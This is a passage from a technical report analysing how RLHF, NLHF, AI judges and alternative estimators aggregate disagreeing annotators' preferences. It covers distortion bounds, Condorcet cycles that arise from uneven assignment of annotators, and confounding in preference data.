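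AI judges, which compare both responses directly, were also decisive. A language model with a widely used judging prompt picked a winner in 73% of MultiPref comparisons where annotators agreed and 74% of those where they disagreed. In HelpSteer2 the figures were 65% and 57%. When the MultiPref annotators disagreed and one response complied with a request while the other refused, the judge favoured compliance 68% of the time and refusal 18%. A developer who replaced annotators with such a judge would therefore get labels that favour compliance fairly consistently in cases where people disagree.

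Models can learn more about disagreement if they are trained to predict it. Zhang and colleagues used all the annotators' labels to train a model that predicts a mean and a variance for each response's score. Its AUROC for identifying divisive pairs was 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.582 on HelpSteer2. A model that predicted the whole distribution of scores reached 0.648 on HelpSteer2. Both models did better than guessing, which would score 0.5, but they would still misclassify many divisive pairs.

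### Calibrating AI judges to a population

Single labels can, in principle, teach a model the correct share. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, trained AI judges to state a probability p and rewarded them with 1 − (p − y)², where y is 1 or 0 according to a single label. If a share s of the population would give the label 1, the expected reward is

1 − s(1 − p)² − (1 − s)p².

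Its derivative with respect to p is 2(s − p), so p = s maximises it. Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently flexible judge that maximises this reward over the whole population outputs the true share for almost every comparison. Cross-entropy has the same property, so the same difficulty remains. With finite data, the judge has to infer s for each pair from labels on other pairs.

Li and colleagues trained some judges by reinforcement learning on 50,000 prompts with one label each, and others by supervised learning on 5,000 prompts with ten labels each, so both groups used 50,000 labels. For judges built on Gemma 2 9B, the mean squared error against shares estimated from ten labels was 0.076 with single labels and 0.097 with repeated labels. The researchers attribute the lower error with single labels to the greater variety of prompts. They may be right, but the training method also differed,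 so the experiment does not isolate the effect of variety.

Even the better figure corresponds to a typical (root-mean-square) error of about 28 percentage points. Without the random variation in the ten-label estimates, the error would still be at least 23 points (own arithmetic). Errors of this size would reverse many close majorities.

The population was also artificial. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash supplied the labels, taking on a randomly chosen persona each time, so the judges learned the distribution of one model's role-played labels. In a separate test on 1,000 comparisons that three human experts had each labelled, Li and colleagues used only the experts' majority choice. The Gemma judge agreed with it 73% of the time, and GPT-4 66%. This suggests that the judge can often find the human majority, but it doesn't show whether the judge's probabilities match human vote shares.

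Another of their measurements tests whether P(y ≻ y′ | x) and P(y′ ≻ y | x) sum to one, as the game in NLHF requires. AI judges often violate this condition because they favour the response in a particular position. When a judge built on Qwen 2.5 7B was just asked for a probability, the sum differed from one by 0.35 on average. Reinforcement learning reduced the gap to 0.10. With a gap of that size, each response can still have a 0.55 probability of winning when it is in the favoured position. Averaging over both orders would make the probabilities sum to one, but they might still not match the share of people who prefer each response.

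### What the NLHF experiment tested

Munos and colleagues ran an experiment on summaries of Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset, using a preference model with 3 billion parameters fitted to human comparisons. They tried models from 110 million to 11 billion parameters. Larger ones agreed more often with the test labels, but the gain beyond 3 billion was small. The policy was a smaller language model, which they trained on summaries with supervision and then for 10,000 steps with NLHF or RLHF.

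Munos and colleagues compared 14 policies, including the starting policy, an RLHF baseline and several versions of NLHF. They say human judgments would have been ideal, but they used Google's PaLM 2 Large as a proxy and gave it the same expert-rater instructions as the preference model. They estimated each win rate from 2,000 samples, with a margin of error of at most 2.3 percentage points.

The best NLHF policy, which trained against a mixture of mostly the current policy and a little of the reference policy, beat RLHF 59.8% of the time. It also beat each of the other 12 policies, with a lowest win rate of 53.0%, so it is the Condorcet winner among the policies according to this judge. The results also contain a cycle in which a self-play version of NLHF beat another NLHF version (50.1%), which beat RLHF (50.1%), which beat the self-play version (51.1%). These win rates are so close to 50%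 that the cycle may just be sampling error (own arithmetic).

Policies that did well under the training preference model did not always do well when PaLM 2 judged them. Self-play scored 0.741 against RLHF under the training objective but 0.489 under PaLM 2. Part of the gap may come from the penalty for moving away from the reference policy, which only the training figure includes.

A win rate of 59.8% means that one AI judge preferred one policy's summaries in about 60% of the sampled comparisons. The variation comes from the posts and summaries, and possibly from randomness in the judge, so the figure does not estimate how many people would prefer that policy. Munos and colleagues tested the preference model on comparisons with high-confidence labels, which probably exclude many of the pairs that divide people. They could not check whether an output of 0.6 meant that 60% of readers would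 prefer one summary to the other, or whether the equilibrium responded to real diversity among annotators as it does in their three-type example. They present the experiment as a proof of concept and say it does not aim to show that NLHF is better than RLHF.

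## What happens when annotators are unsure or care to different degrees?

Many annotators have graded preferences instead of the fixed choices that vote counting requires. Someone who finds two answers about equally good might pick the first six times out of ten, while someone who finds one of them offensive might reject it almost every time.

With graded preferences, there are three ways to decide which of two responses a population prefers. We could count how many people would choose each response more than half the time. We could average everyone's choice probabilities, as the preference model does. Or we could average utilities, which measure how good each response is for each person. The first two methods agree when each person would make the same choice every time, but in general any two of the three can disagree.

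### Two populations

Suppose 60% of annotators choose A over B with probability 0.6, and the other 40% choose B with probability 0.9. Then

P(A ≻ B) = 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.40.

If these are the only two responses, B is the Condorcet winner of the matrix, although most people lean towards A. Unpenalised NLHF therefore always returns B. In a second population, 70% choose A with probability 0.8 and 30% choose B with probability 0.999. Here P(A ≻ B) is about 0.56, so NLHF returns A.

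To compare utilities, we need a model of how they affect choices. The usual one applies the Bradley–Terry model to each person separately, so that person i chooses A over B with probability σ(β(u_i(A) − u_i(B))), where σ is the logistic function, u_i is the person's utility, and β measures how sharply choices respond to differences in utility. The person's utility gap between A and B is the logarithm of their odds of choosing A, divided by β. The table shows the results (own arithmetic).

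| | First population | Second population |
|---|---|---|
| People who lean towards A | 60% | 70% |
| P(A ≻ B) | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| β × (average utility of A − average utility of B) | −0.64 | −1.10 |
| Unpenalised NLHF returns | B | A |

B has the higher average utility in both populations but loses the headcount in both. NLHF agrees with average utility in the first population and with the headcount in the second.

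The difference comes from how much influence each person has. An annotator who chooses A with probability p moves the average away from one half in proportion to p − 1/2. In the first population, a person who favours B has four times the influence of a person who favours A (0.4 against 0.1), and a utility gap 5.4 times as large. In the second, the influence is only 1.7 times as large (0.499 against 0.3), although the utility gap is five times as large, because p − 1/2 cannot exceed one half. Averaging probabilities is therefore close to averaging utilities when everyone is fairly unsure, and close to majority voting when everyone is nearly certain.

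A large majority's favoured response still wins if its members are reasonably consistent. If every annotator picks their favoured response at least 90% of the time, a response that more than 56% of people favour will win even if the minority is completely certain. If they pick it only 60% of the time, the majority may need to exceed 83% (own arithmetic).

### Should confident annotators count for more?

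A defender of NLHF can reply that the result in the first population is a merit because, unlike a headcount, it takes into account how much people care. The people who lean towards A are close to indifferent and would lose little if they got B, while the people who favour B would lose much more if they got A.

This reply assumes that people who choose more consistently also care more, which needn't be true. An annotator may reject a summary every time because of a misspelled name but care little about it. Another may hesitate between two answers about a medical treatment because both raise serious concerns. Annotators who rush will also look indifferent. Suppose the minority in the first population has a β of 5 and the majority has a β of 1. Their choice probabilities correspond to utility gaps of 0.44 and 0.41 respectively, so the two groups care almost equally, and A has the higher average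 utility. But P(A ≻ B) is still 0.40 and NLHF still returns B (own arithmetic).

The reply also changes the goal from majority support to average utility, which is debatable. Halpern and colleagues compare a response that gives everyone a utility of 2 with one that gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The averages are equal, but a rule that multiplies utilities ranks the first response higher because it spreads utility more evenly. A developer who wants to maximise average utility therefore has to argue for that goal separately, and also needs to know how close NLHF comes to achieving it.

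### How much average utility can NLHF lose?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, give a worst-case bound for when annotators care to different degrees. They assume that every person's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that everyone chooses according to a Bradley–Terry model with the same β. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method delivers. A distortion of 2 means that the method might deliver only half the best achievable average utility.

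They prove that, with unlimited data, the distortion of NLHF is

(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

For large β this is approximately β/2, which Gölz and colleagues write as (1/2 + o(1))β, where o(1) is a term that vanishes as β grows. If each person supplies one comparison and there are many possible responses, no method can guarantee lower distortion. The table gives the bound for three values of β. The distortion in the middle row is from Gölz and colleagues, and the other entries are this report's own arithmetic.

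| β | Chance of choosing a response of utility 0 over one of utility 1 | Distortion of NLHF | Guaranteed share of the best average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 1.08 | 92% |
| 4.6 | 1% | 2.34 | 43% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 5.00 | 20% |

Gölz and colleagues consider 2.34 a reasonable worst-case guarantee, but the guarantee gets weaker as annotators become more reliable. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, explain that a larger β makes choices follow the order of utilities more closely, but that choices without randomness no longer show how strong a preference is. The theorem therefore gives no finite guarantee about average utility when choices have no randomness, which is also when P is an exact vote count.

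The proof relies on the shape of the logistic function. Its slope at zero is L = 1/4, but it flattens as the utility gap grows. Over the full range of gaps, from 0 to 1, its average slope per unit of βd, where d is the gap, is ℓ = (σ(β) − 1/2)/β, which is smaller than L. Someone who slightly prefers x to y therefore affects the win rate more per unit of utility than someone who strongly prefers it. For a person with utilities u(x) and u(y), these two slopes give

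σ(β(u(x) − u(y))) − 1/2 ≤ β(L · u(x) − ℓ · u(y)).

If u(x) > u(y), the left side is at most βL(u(x) − u(y)), and replacing L with the smaller ℓ in front of u(y) can only increase this bound. If u(y) > u(x), the left side is at most βℓ(u(x) − u(y)), and replacing ℓ with L in front of u(x) can only increase this bound. The right side is linear in the utilities, so averaging it over people replaces each utility with its population average.

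An NLHF policy π wins at least half the time against every permitted opponent, including π*, the policy with the highest average utility U. Applying the inequality to responses drawn from these two policies gives 0 ≤ L · U(π) − ℓ · U(π*), so U(π*)/U(π) is at most L/ℓ, which equals the formula above.

To see why no method can do better, suppose β is 4.6 and 19% of people give one response, a, a utility of 1 and every other response 0. The remaining 81% give a a utility of 0 and every other response 0.1. Every pairwise probability is one half, but the average utility of a is 0.187 and that of each other response is 0.081, a ratio of 2.3 (own arithmetic). The comparisons look the same whichever response is a, so a method can only guess. The ratio approaches 2.34 as the majority's preference becomes milder and the minority smaller. Extra information may help. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues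 show that data on how long people take to choose can identify the average preference, if each decision follows a standard model in which people accumulate evidence until they reach a threshold.

The second population in the earlier table shows a smaller loss. β must be at least 6.9 for the utilities of its most confident people to fit between 0 and 1. With that β, and a utility of 0 for each person's less favoured response, the average utility is 0.14 for A and 0.30 for B. NLHF returns A, so the average utility is lower than B's by a factor of 2.1, which is within the bound of 3.5 (own arithmetic).

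### Do score-based methods do worse?

Gölz and colleagues show that if the policy may move any distance from the reference policy, RLHF's worst-case distortion is at least (1 − o(1))β, about twice that of NLHF when β is large. They also prove that it is never more than the square of the NLHF bound, which is about 5.5 when β is 4.6 (own arithmetic).

When the trained policy can move only a limited distance from the reference policy, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β. In an example of this, annotators compare responses a and b mostly with a third response, c, and rarely with each other. The Bradley–Terry scores mainly fit the comparisons with c, which can put a and b in the wrong order. The reference policy almost never produces c, so the trained policy cannot give c much probability and has to choose between a and b, and it prefers the worse one. NLHF avoids this because it uses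 the comparison between a and b directly.

The mismatch between the data and the reference policy is essential. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues analyse a version of RLHF that clips extreme scores. In a representative regime, its distortion grows in proportion to βB, up to logarithmic factors, where B bounds the logarithm of the ratio between the data distribution and the reference policy. If the compared responses come from the reference policy, the distortion is proportional to β, as for NLHF, though possibly with a larger constant.

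*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* says in its lay summary that RLHF in the matched case can be nearly as useful on average as the best possible model. The stated bound does not establish this for large β, since even NLHF's smaller constant allows a policy to lose more than half of the achievable utility. But the result means that a developer who collects comparisons of the reference policy's own responses has much less reason to expect a large advantage from NLHF.

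### What the distortion theorem assumes

Gölz and colleagues assume that each annotator is drawn independently from a single population and that pairs are chosen without regard to who will judge them. Some pairs may appear far more often than others, as long as every pair has some chance of appearing. The proof compares average utilities across responses, so the annotators for every pair must come from the same population. If clinicians judged one pair and patients another, the two win rates would depend on averages over different groups.

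They also treat each prompt separately and set aside the problem of generalising from one prompt to another, which is a large omission. Under their finite-data bound, if a prompt had 1,000 possible responses that were equally common in the comparisons, the error terms would exceed the entire 0-to-1 utility scale until that prompt had several million comparisons (own arithmetic, ignoring constant factors). Real datasets usually have only a few comparisons per prompt.

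The guarantee also holds for NLHF with a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, but only relative to policies that move no further from the reference than the trained policy does. If a strong penalty keeps the trained policy close to the reference, it can satisfy the guarantee while delivering much less utility than a policy allowed to move further.

Finally, the theorem does not guarantee that the result follows the majority's preference. When NLHF returns B in the first population, it maximises average utility against the wishes of 60% of people. Brodkey and colleagues note that the guarantee covers only the population as a whole, so it does not protect particular groups either. Gölz and colleagues call high average utility "necessary, but not sufficient" for aligning a model with people who disagree.

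### Learning only which response is better

In the examples where NLHF loses utility, the distribution of preferences is lopsided, because many people slightly prefer one response and a few strongly prefer the other. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) shows that a score-based method can recover the order of average utilities if the distribution is symmetric. The method learns one score per response, like standard RLHF, but uses a different loss.

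Aouad and colleagues show that standard training gives a biased average of people's utilities when people differ. In a model where each person's utility is a weighted sum of a response's features and feature differences are normally distributed, the fitted weights are proportional to a weighted average of people's individual weights. Each person counts in proportion to the average of p(1 − p), where p is their probability of choosing one response over the other. This factor is 0.24 when p is 0.6 and 0.09 when p is 0.9, so confident people have less influence than their utilities warrant.

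Aouad and colleagues conclude that people who care extremely strongly are ignored in the limit. Under the same assumptions, however, the factor falls in inverse proportion to the size of a person's utilities, so their influence levels off instead of disappearing (own arithmetic). The influence of confident annotators in P has the same ceiling.

The sign estimator replaces cross-entropy with the loss

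− average of (2Y − 1) · sign(s(x) − s(x′)),

where s is the score and Y is 1 if the annotator chose x and 0 if they chose x′. A correctly ordered pair lowers the total by one and a wrongly ordered pair raises it by one, however large the score difference. Because the sign function is flat, ordinary training would have no gradient to follow, so Aouad and colleagues use a smooth approximation that they make steeper during training.

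The change makes score-based training more like majority voting. If every response has its own adjustable score, minimising the loss means finding the ranking that least contradicts the majority margins, with more weight on pairs that appear more often. Moving a Condorcet winner to the top of any ranking removes every contradiction involving it and adds none, so the sign estimator always ranks a Condorcet winner first (own derivation). In the five-person colour example, it would rank blue first, whereas standard training ranks red first.

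The symmetry assumption links majorities to average utility. Let t be the first response's average utility minus the second's, and suppose individual utility differences are spread symmetrically around t. If t is zero, every person who prefers the first response has a counterpart who prefers the second equally strongly, so P is one half. Raising t raises everyone's probability of choosing the first response. P is therefore above one half exactly when the first response has the higher average utility. Aouad and colleagues state the assumption for each response separately, but the proof requires the stronger assumption that the utility difference between two responses is symmetric.

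If this stronger condition holds for every pair, the majorities follow the order of average utilities, so they cannot form a cycle. When no two responses tie, the response with the highest average utility is the Condorcet winner, and unpenalised NLHF selects it with no loss. A headcount gives the same answer, because the median of a symmetric distribution equals its mean (own derivation).

Without symmetry, the sign estimator can fail in the same way as NLHF. Aouad and colleagues motivate the estimator with an example in which 70% of people prefer one option by 1 unit of utility and 30% prefer the other by much more. If the minority's preference is 10 units strong, their option is better by 2.3 units on average. But the majority's option still wins 51% of comparisons, so the sign estimator would also choose it (own arithmetic).

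### The simulation

Aouad and colleagues tested the method on simulated people without imposing symmetry. They took 200 personas from a collection of "digital twins", each based on a real person's answers to about 500 survey questions. They prompted GPT-4o-mini with a summary of each persona's survey to get the probability that the persona would prefer one response over the other, for each of 43,834 pairs from a dataset of helpfulness comparisons. They then fitted a utility function to each persona's probabilities, using 2,880 features from another language model, and treated the average of the 200 functions as the truth.

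To generate training labels, they drew 4,000 users from the personas, with repetition, and had each choose between the responses in five pairs. They varied the amount of training data and gave their main results for 200,000 comparisons. They measured the share of pairs in which the learned scores and the true average utility ranked the two responses differently. This share fell from 12% with standard training to 8% with the sign estimator, a difference of about 1,750 of the 43,834 pairs (own arithmetic). The angle between the learned and true utility directions fell from 63° to 41°.

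The sign estimator also did better than a method that used users' identities to sort them into two, three or five groups and fitted a separate model to each group. The sign estimator's advantage over standard training grew when the researchers exaggerated the differences between personas. In the original data, two random personas' probabilities of choosing a response differed by only 10 percentage points on average, so the main result comes from a fairly uniform population.

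One language model supplied all the preferences, and the true utilities had the same mathematical form as the scores the method learned. Both features make the task easier than learning from real people, whose average utility is unknown. In the conference version of *The Sign Estimator*, Aouad and colleagues report that the method also predicts preferences more accurately than standard training on real human-feedback datasets. More accurate predictions do not show that the scores follow average utility, because the second population's choices would favour A however much the minority cared.

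## What happens when different people label different comparisons?

A matrix of learned probabilities records majority votes only if the same people vote on every pair. If different annotators label different pairs, each entry may be an accurate average over a different group of people.

Suppose the annotators fall into groups. Let p_k(y ≻ y′) be the probability that a member of group k chooses y over y′, and let w_k(y, y′) be the group's share of the labels on that pair. For a given prompt, the general formula for the learned probability then becomes

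P(y ≻ y′) = Σ_k w_k(y, y′) · p_k(y ≻ y′).

The weights sum to one, so P lies between the lowest and highest group values. Who labels a comparison can therefore reverse its result only if the groups disagree on it.

This is why, as with the countries discussed earlier, a response that wins in every group stays the Condorcet winner however the groups divide the comparisons. But this assumes that the mix of people within each group is the same for every pair. If the annotators in one country choose pairs according to their own tastes, that country's p_k no longer describes a fixed set of people. We then have to treat each person as a separate group, and the guarantee covers only a response that every person prefers to every alternative.

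### A Condorcet winner turns into a mixture

Suppose 60% of annotators (A-supporters) rank three responses A, B, C, and 40% (B-supporters) rank them B, C, A. If everyone judges every pair, A beats both alternatives by 60% to 40%, so it is the Condorcet winner. Now suppose A-supporters supply 70% of the labels on A and B but only 30% of the labels on A and C. The calculations for these two groups, here and below, are this report's own.

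| Comparison | Share of people | Share of labels from A-supporters | Learned probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.6 | 70% | 0.7 |
| B over C | 1.0 | any | 1.0 |
| C over A | 0.4 | 30% | 0.7 |

The learned matrix contains a cycle with margins of 0.4, 1.0 and 0.4. By the earlier rule for three-way cycles, the unpenalised equilibrium returns A with probability 5/9 and B and C with probability 2/9 each. But everyone ranks C below B, so a maximal lottery based on accurate vote shares would never select C.

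Checking the overall composition of the data could miss the problem. If A-supporters also supply 80% of the labels comparing B and C, and each pair has the same number of labels, they supply 60% of all labels, which matches their share of the population.

Smaller imbalances can also change the outcome. Suppose the developer assigns pairs at random, but A-supporters skip just over a third of the comparisons between A and C. They then supply slightly less than half of the completed labels on that pair, so C narrowly beats A. C's probability rises from zero to about 17%, and A gets the rest. In the worst case, A-supporters label every comparison between A and B and just under half of the comparisons between A and C, and C's probability approaches 50%.

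Assignment can also produce a false winner without a cycle. If A-supporters supply less than half of the labels on A and B, B beats both alternatives and NLHF always returns B. Score-based training ranks B first here even with perfect assignment, because B's unanimous win over C gives it the highest average win rate. The uneven assignment in the table leaves that order unchanged, so it changes only the result of NLHF, the method designed to find the Condorcet winner.

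### Checking three responses at a time

Some of these errors leave a trace in the matrix. Someone with a consistent ranking can hold one or two of the preferences "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A". Holding all three would be a cycle, and holding none would be a cycle in the opposite direction. If the same annotators judge all three pairs with the same weights, averaging over them gives

1 ≤ P(A ≻ B) + P(B ≻ C) + P(C ≻ A) ≤ 2.

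In the table the sum is 2.4, so no single electorate of people with consistent rankings could have produced these probabilities. More generally, if A-supporters supply a share a of the labels on A and B and a share c of the labels on A and C, the sum is 2 + a − c. A false cycle in this example requires a to be above one half and c to be below one half, so the sum always violates the bound when there is a false cycle.

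The bound also applies to people who waver, as long as each choice follows some ranking they hold at that moment. Choice theorists call this a random utility model. *Primary Facets Of Order Polytopes* (2015) explains that such models can produce exactly those tables of pairwise probabilities that are weighted averages of rankings. In a three-way cycle from such a model, at least one majority is therefore no larger than two thirds. The majorities of 51%, 70% and 90% in the earlier example of majority labels sum to 2.11, which exceeds the bound. That cycle would require annotators with cyclic preferences or different electorates for different pairs (own arithmetic).

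A developer can run this test by querying the preference model on three responses to the same prompt, without knowing who labelled anything. But a violation has several possible causes. Some annotators may have cyclic preferences, or the circumstances in which people judged may have differed from pair to pair. There may also be too few labels, since three single labels from three people can form a cycle with a sum of 3, or the model may have estimated the shares badly. To show that the violation came from assigning different people to different pairs, the developer would need one group of people to label all three pairs often enough to estimate the shares again.

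Passing the test is weak evidence that the electorates match. If A-supporters supply 45% of the labels on A and B and 60% of those on A and C, the sum is 1.85, which passes, but the winner has changed from A to B. A model that gives each response a Bradley–Terry score always passes, even if the labels it was trained on do not, because the Bradley–Terry model is itself a random utility model.

With many responses, a matrix can satisfy the bound for every set of three and still not be an average of rankings. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) faced this problem when testing whether language models chose consistently among seven moral principles. The researchers listed all 5,040 possible rankings of the principles and used a linear program to check whether some weighted average of them matched the 21 pairwise probabilities. The same check for ten responses would require about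 3.6 million rankings. Even passing this complete test shows only that some population with consistent rankings could have produced the matrix, and that may not be the population whose majority the developer wants.

### When annotators count once per label

The weights can be wrong even if they are the same for every pair. Someone who labels 200 comparisons has ten times the influence of someone who labels 20. Suppose each B-supporter labels every pair more than 1.5 times as often as each A-supporter does. B-supporters then supply most of the labels despite being 40% of the people, and B becomes the Condorcet winner. The sum over the three pairs is still exactly 2, so the test does not detect the problem.

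Public datasets differ in how evenly annotators share the work. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes Community Alignment, a collection of comparisons from five countries. *ResponseRank* (2025) gives counts for MultiPref. *Hotter and Colder* (2025) reports both the mean and the median, but its data are ratings of sentiment and emotion in Icelandic blog comments, not preferences.

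| Dataset | Annotators | Labels | Labels per annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | 233,319 | Median 67 |
| MultiPref | 227 | 41,844 (own arithmetic) | Mean 184 (own arithmetic) |
| Icelandic blog comments | 170 | About 19,300 (own arithmetic) | Mean 113.7, median 27.5 |

The most active annotator in Community Alignment took part in 249 conversations, almost ten times the median of 26. But the mean number of comparisons per annotator is about 65 (own arithmetic), close to the median number of comparisons, so no small group dominates the data. In the Icelandic project, the mean is four times the median, so a small number of people contributed much of the data.

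The Icelandic project also shows how an electorate can vary within a dataset. Its organisers recruited most participants through Facebook groups, with advertisements about detecting hate speech and toxic behaviour, which they think helps explain why those categories received so many labels. Fewer people completed the later tasks, and the organisers warn of possible annotator bias in tasks with few labels.

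Every comparison in MultiPref has four labels, two from people with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two from ordinary crowdworkers. Experts therefore have half the votes on every pair, however rare they are among the model's users. If a developer kept one random label per comparison, as *ResponseRank* does to imitate typical data collection, experts would still supply about half the labels overall, but each comparison would have a vote from only one of the two groups.

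Giving every annotator equal weight may change little. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) calculated an average for each category of comparison twice, once with equal weight for each comparison and once with equal weight for each annotator. The results differed by less than one point in every category. However, the analysis covered only 44 cases, and because it averaged absolute values, it could not show whether the weighting changed which option the majority preferred.

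Constant weights at least give the result a coherent interpretation. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) treats training data as a joint distribution over annotators and queries, and assumes that each person's utility is a weighted sum of a response's features. In this model, if choices have no randomness and each annotator's share of the labels is the same on every query, RLHF with pooled labels has the same average effect on people's welfare as a random dictatorship, which picks one annotator at random and follows that person's choices. Someone who supplies 5% of the labels would be picked 5% of the time. If the shares vary from query to query, there is no single set of probabilities for picking the dictator.

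A workforce can be unrepresentative of the public even if its annotators are weighted equally. OpenAI screened annotators for InstructGPT partly by how well they agreed with its researchers. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), agreement below 75% led to a "soft" rejection, and the researchers also scored candidates' sample answers to sensitive prompts. If the researchers agreed with the B-supporters in the example, an A-supporter would match them on only one of the three pairs. A real screening test covers many comparisons, most of them probably less divisive, so it would disadvantage A-supporters less.

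Whether this screening is a flaw depends on the annotators' role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* classifies InstructGPT under an "extension" model, in which annotators apply the designers' judgment on a larger scale, so it is sensible to require agreement with the designers. But a Condorcet winner in such data is the majority choice of people selected for that agreement, and the designers cannot present it as the public's choice.

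### Confounding in choices and labels

Confounding occurs when a hidden factor influences both a treatment and its outcome. Here, the treatment is the comparison and the outcome is the label. *Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice* (Tomlinson, Ugander and Benson, 2021) studies the same problem in consumer choice and shows that pooled choices match the population average if people's options do not depend on who they are, or if everyone has the same preferences. If both conditions fail, the pooled choices can be misleading.

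In the example, a quarter of the population are cat people, who choose a dog over a cat with probability 1/4. The rest are dog people, who choose the dog with probability 3/4. Adding a fish to the options doesn't change anyone's choice between the cat and the dog. But three quarters of the cat people see only a cat and a dog, while three quarters of the dog people see the fish as well.

| Options | Observed share choosing a dog | Share if everyone saw these options |
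|---|---|---|
| Cat, dog | 50% | 62.5% |
| Cat, dog, fish | 70% | 62.5% |

An analyst would conclude that the fish makes dogs more attractive. Tomlinson and colleagues prove that confounding of this kind can produce any pattern of choice probabilities, even if every individual is rational. An equivalent result holds for pairwise data. If two annotators have exactly opposite rankings, they disagree on every pair, so giving 90% of a pair's labels to the annotator who prefers y makes P(y ≻ y′) equal 0.9. Any preference matrix can arise in this way (own derivation), so without some restriction on how labels are assigned to annotators, we can't infer anything from the matrix about what the two annotators prefer.

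Two surveys of how San Francisco residents travel to work and to the shops show evidence of confounding. The analysts inferred each person's options from their circumstances, for example counting walking as an option only for trips of less than four miles. Models in which the available options affect one another's appeal initially fitted much better than simpler models, with p-values below 10⁻¹⁰. When Tomlinson and colleagues controlled for the travellers' characteristics, the improvement was no longer significant (p = 0.08 for work and 0.36 for shopping). However, similar effects in hotel bookings from the travel site Expedia remained significant after controls, so confounding does not explain all such effects.

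Kobalczyk and van der Schaar apply the causal approach to language models in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*. They stress that the no-confounding assumption is about who scores the texts, not what the texts contain. Medical experts, for example, tend to ask specialised questions, receive answers full of jargon, and like such answers more than other users do. If users rate only the answers to their own questions, a model may learn that jargon is good on specialised topics from data that don't include patients' preferences.

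They tested this on an extended version of the helpfulness and harmlessness dataset mentioned earlier, which has synthetic labels for both objectives on every comparison. This let them vary ρ, the probability that a comparison's prompt came from the part of the data that matched the annotator's objective. At ρ = 1 the prompt's source always matches the objective, as in the original data, and at ρ = 0.5 the two are unrelated. They trained score-based models on six datasets with different values of ρ and gave each model the objective behind each label.

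At ρ = 1, the models predicted labels well when the prompt matched the objective, but when it did not, their accuracy was just under 55%, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy on mismatched cases improved as ρ fell. A model with a shared representation of the text and a separate output for each objective did better than one that received the objective as an extra input. Training the shared representation to contain no information about the objective helped further.

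In this experiment the annotators differ between prompts, so it does not test whether assigning different annotators to different comparisons creates false cycles among responses to one prompt. It does show that having different people label different prompts can cause problems, because a preference model that generalises across those prompts may apply one group's preferences to another group's questions.

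Failing to record who made each comparison can also cause problems when annotators are assigned at random. Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, simulated one annotator who likes iced coffee and another who likes hot coffee. The simulation picked an annotator at random for each pair of temperatures and did not record which one. A model trained as if there were a single annotator ended up favoring lukewarm coffee, which neither of them likes.

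They found the same effect in a language model when one simulated annotator favoured short sentences and another favoured long ones. After training on 32,768 comparisons, the model often wrote sentences of medium length. When the labels instead came from a single simulated annotator who liked both short and long sentences, the model learned to write both.

Annotator identity did not affect which pairs an annotator saw, so the same mix of annotators judged every pair and the averages were correct, although Dumoulin and colleagues call identity a confounding factor. The model failed because it fitted one score per response to choices that no single score could explain. A preference model that takes both coffees as input could represent those averages exactly, but an extreme does not always win on average. On the simulation's temperature scale, a coffee at 1.5 beats the hot-coffee drinker's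 favourite, at 2.5, about 63% of the time (own arithmetic), because the hot-coffee drinker only mildly prefers the warmer cup while the iced-coffee drinker almost always picks the cooler one.

### Does a preference model depend on its data?

Munos and colleagues claim that a preference model does not depend on its data distribution, but their derivation supports this only for the distribution of prompts and responses. If the annotators for every pair come from the same population, comparing A with B ten times as often as A with C makes the estimate of P(A ≻ B) more precise but does not change the value it converges to.

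Unpenalised NLHF selects A regardless of how often each response appears, which is a real advantage over some other methods. In *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) study identity preference optimization (IPO), which trains a policy to have a high win rate against the responses in the dataset. They prove that, for any fixed sampling distribution, IPO fails to give the Condorcet winner the highest probability under some preferences. With the true vote shares of the A- and B-supporters and a uniform reference policy, IPO favours A only if C makes up less than a fifth of the sampled responses. Otherwise B does at least as well, because it beats C unanimously.

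The derivation does not cover changes in who labels which pairs. Munos and colleagues point out that a developer can keep adding to one preference model as the policy improves, instead of fitting a new reward model in each round. Suppose that in round one the policy produces A and B, and a workforce with 70% A-supporters compares them. By round two the policy also produces C, and a new workforce with 30% A-supporters compares it with A. The labels from each round accurately reflect the views of that round's workforce, but a model trained on both rounds learns the cycle with a sum of 2.4. The reuse that Munos and colleagues recommend can therefore create electorates that vary by pair.

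Even for responses, the claim depends on having enough data. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar trained models on labels that followed a weighted average of two qualities, truthfulness and instruction-following, and varied the correlation between the two in the training comparisons. They tested the models on pairs in which one response was more truthful and the other followed instructions better. Accuracy fell from 64.5% with no correlation in training to 57.8% with a correlation of 0.9. These models were score-based, but a score can represent a weighted average, so the drop came from the difficulty of separating two qualities that usually appear together. A preference model would face the same difficulty.

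The derivation also doesn't cover responses that never appear in the data. Zhang, Milli and colleagues gave everyday prompts to 21 language models and sampled sets of four responses. On average, only 15% of the sets contained a response that expressed traditional values, such as religious belief, although many people in their survey of 15,000 preferred such responses. When the researchers asked a model to write four responses with diverse values, the share rose to 60%. Votes between secular answers don't show how people would vote if one of the answers were religious, so a preference model has to extrapolate.

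### Remedies and what they require

Random assignment makes who labels a comparison independent of what is being compared. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe randomly allocating prompts and responses across a representative population as the gold standard. This requires people to judge questions they didn't ask, some of which they may not understand. A less demanding option is to randomise within each prompt. For example, clinicians could judge all the medical answers, with pairs assigned to them at random. Every pair for a prompt then has the same electorate, provided that clinicians do not skip pairs selectively. A model could still apply the clinicians' preferences to other prompts.

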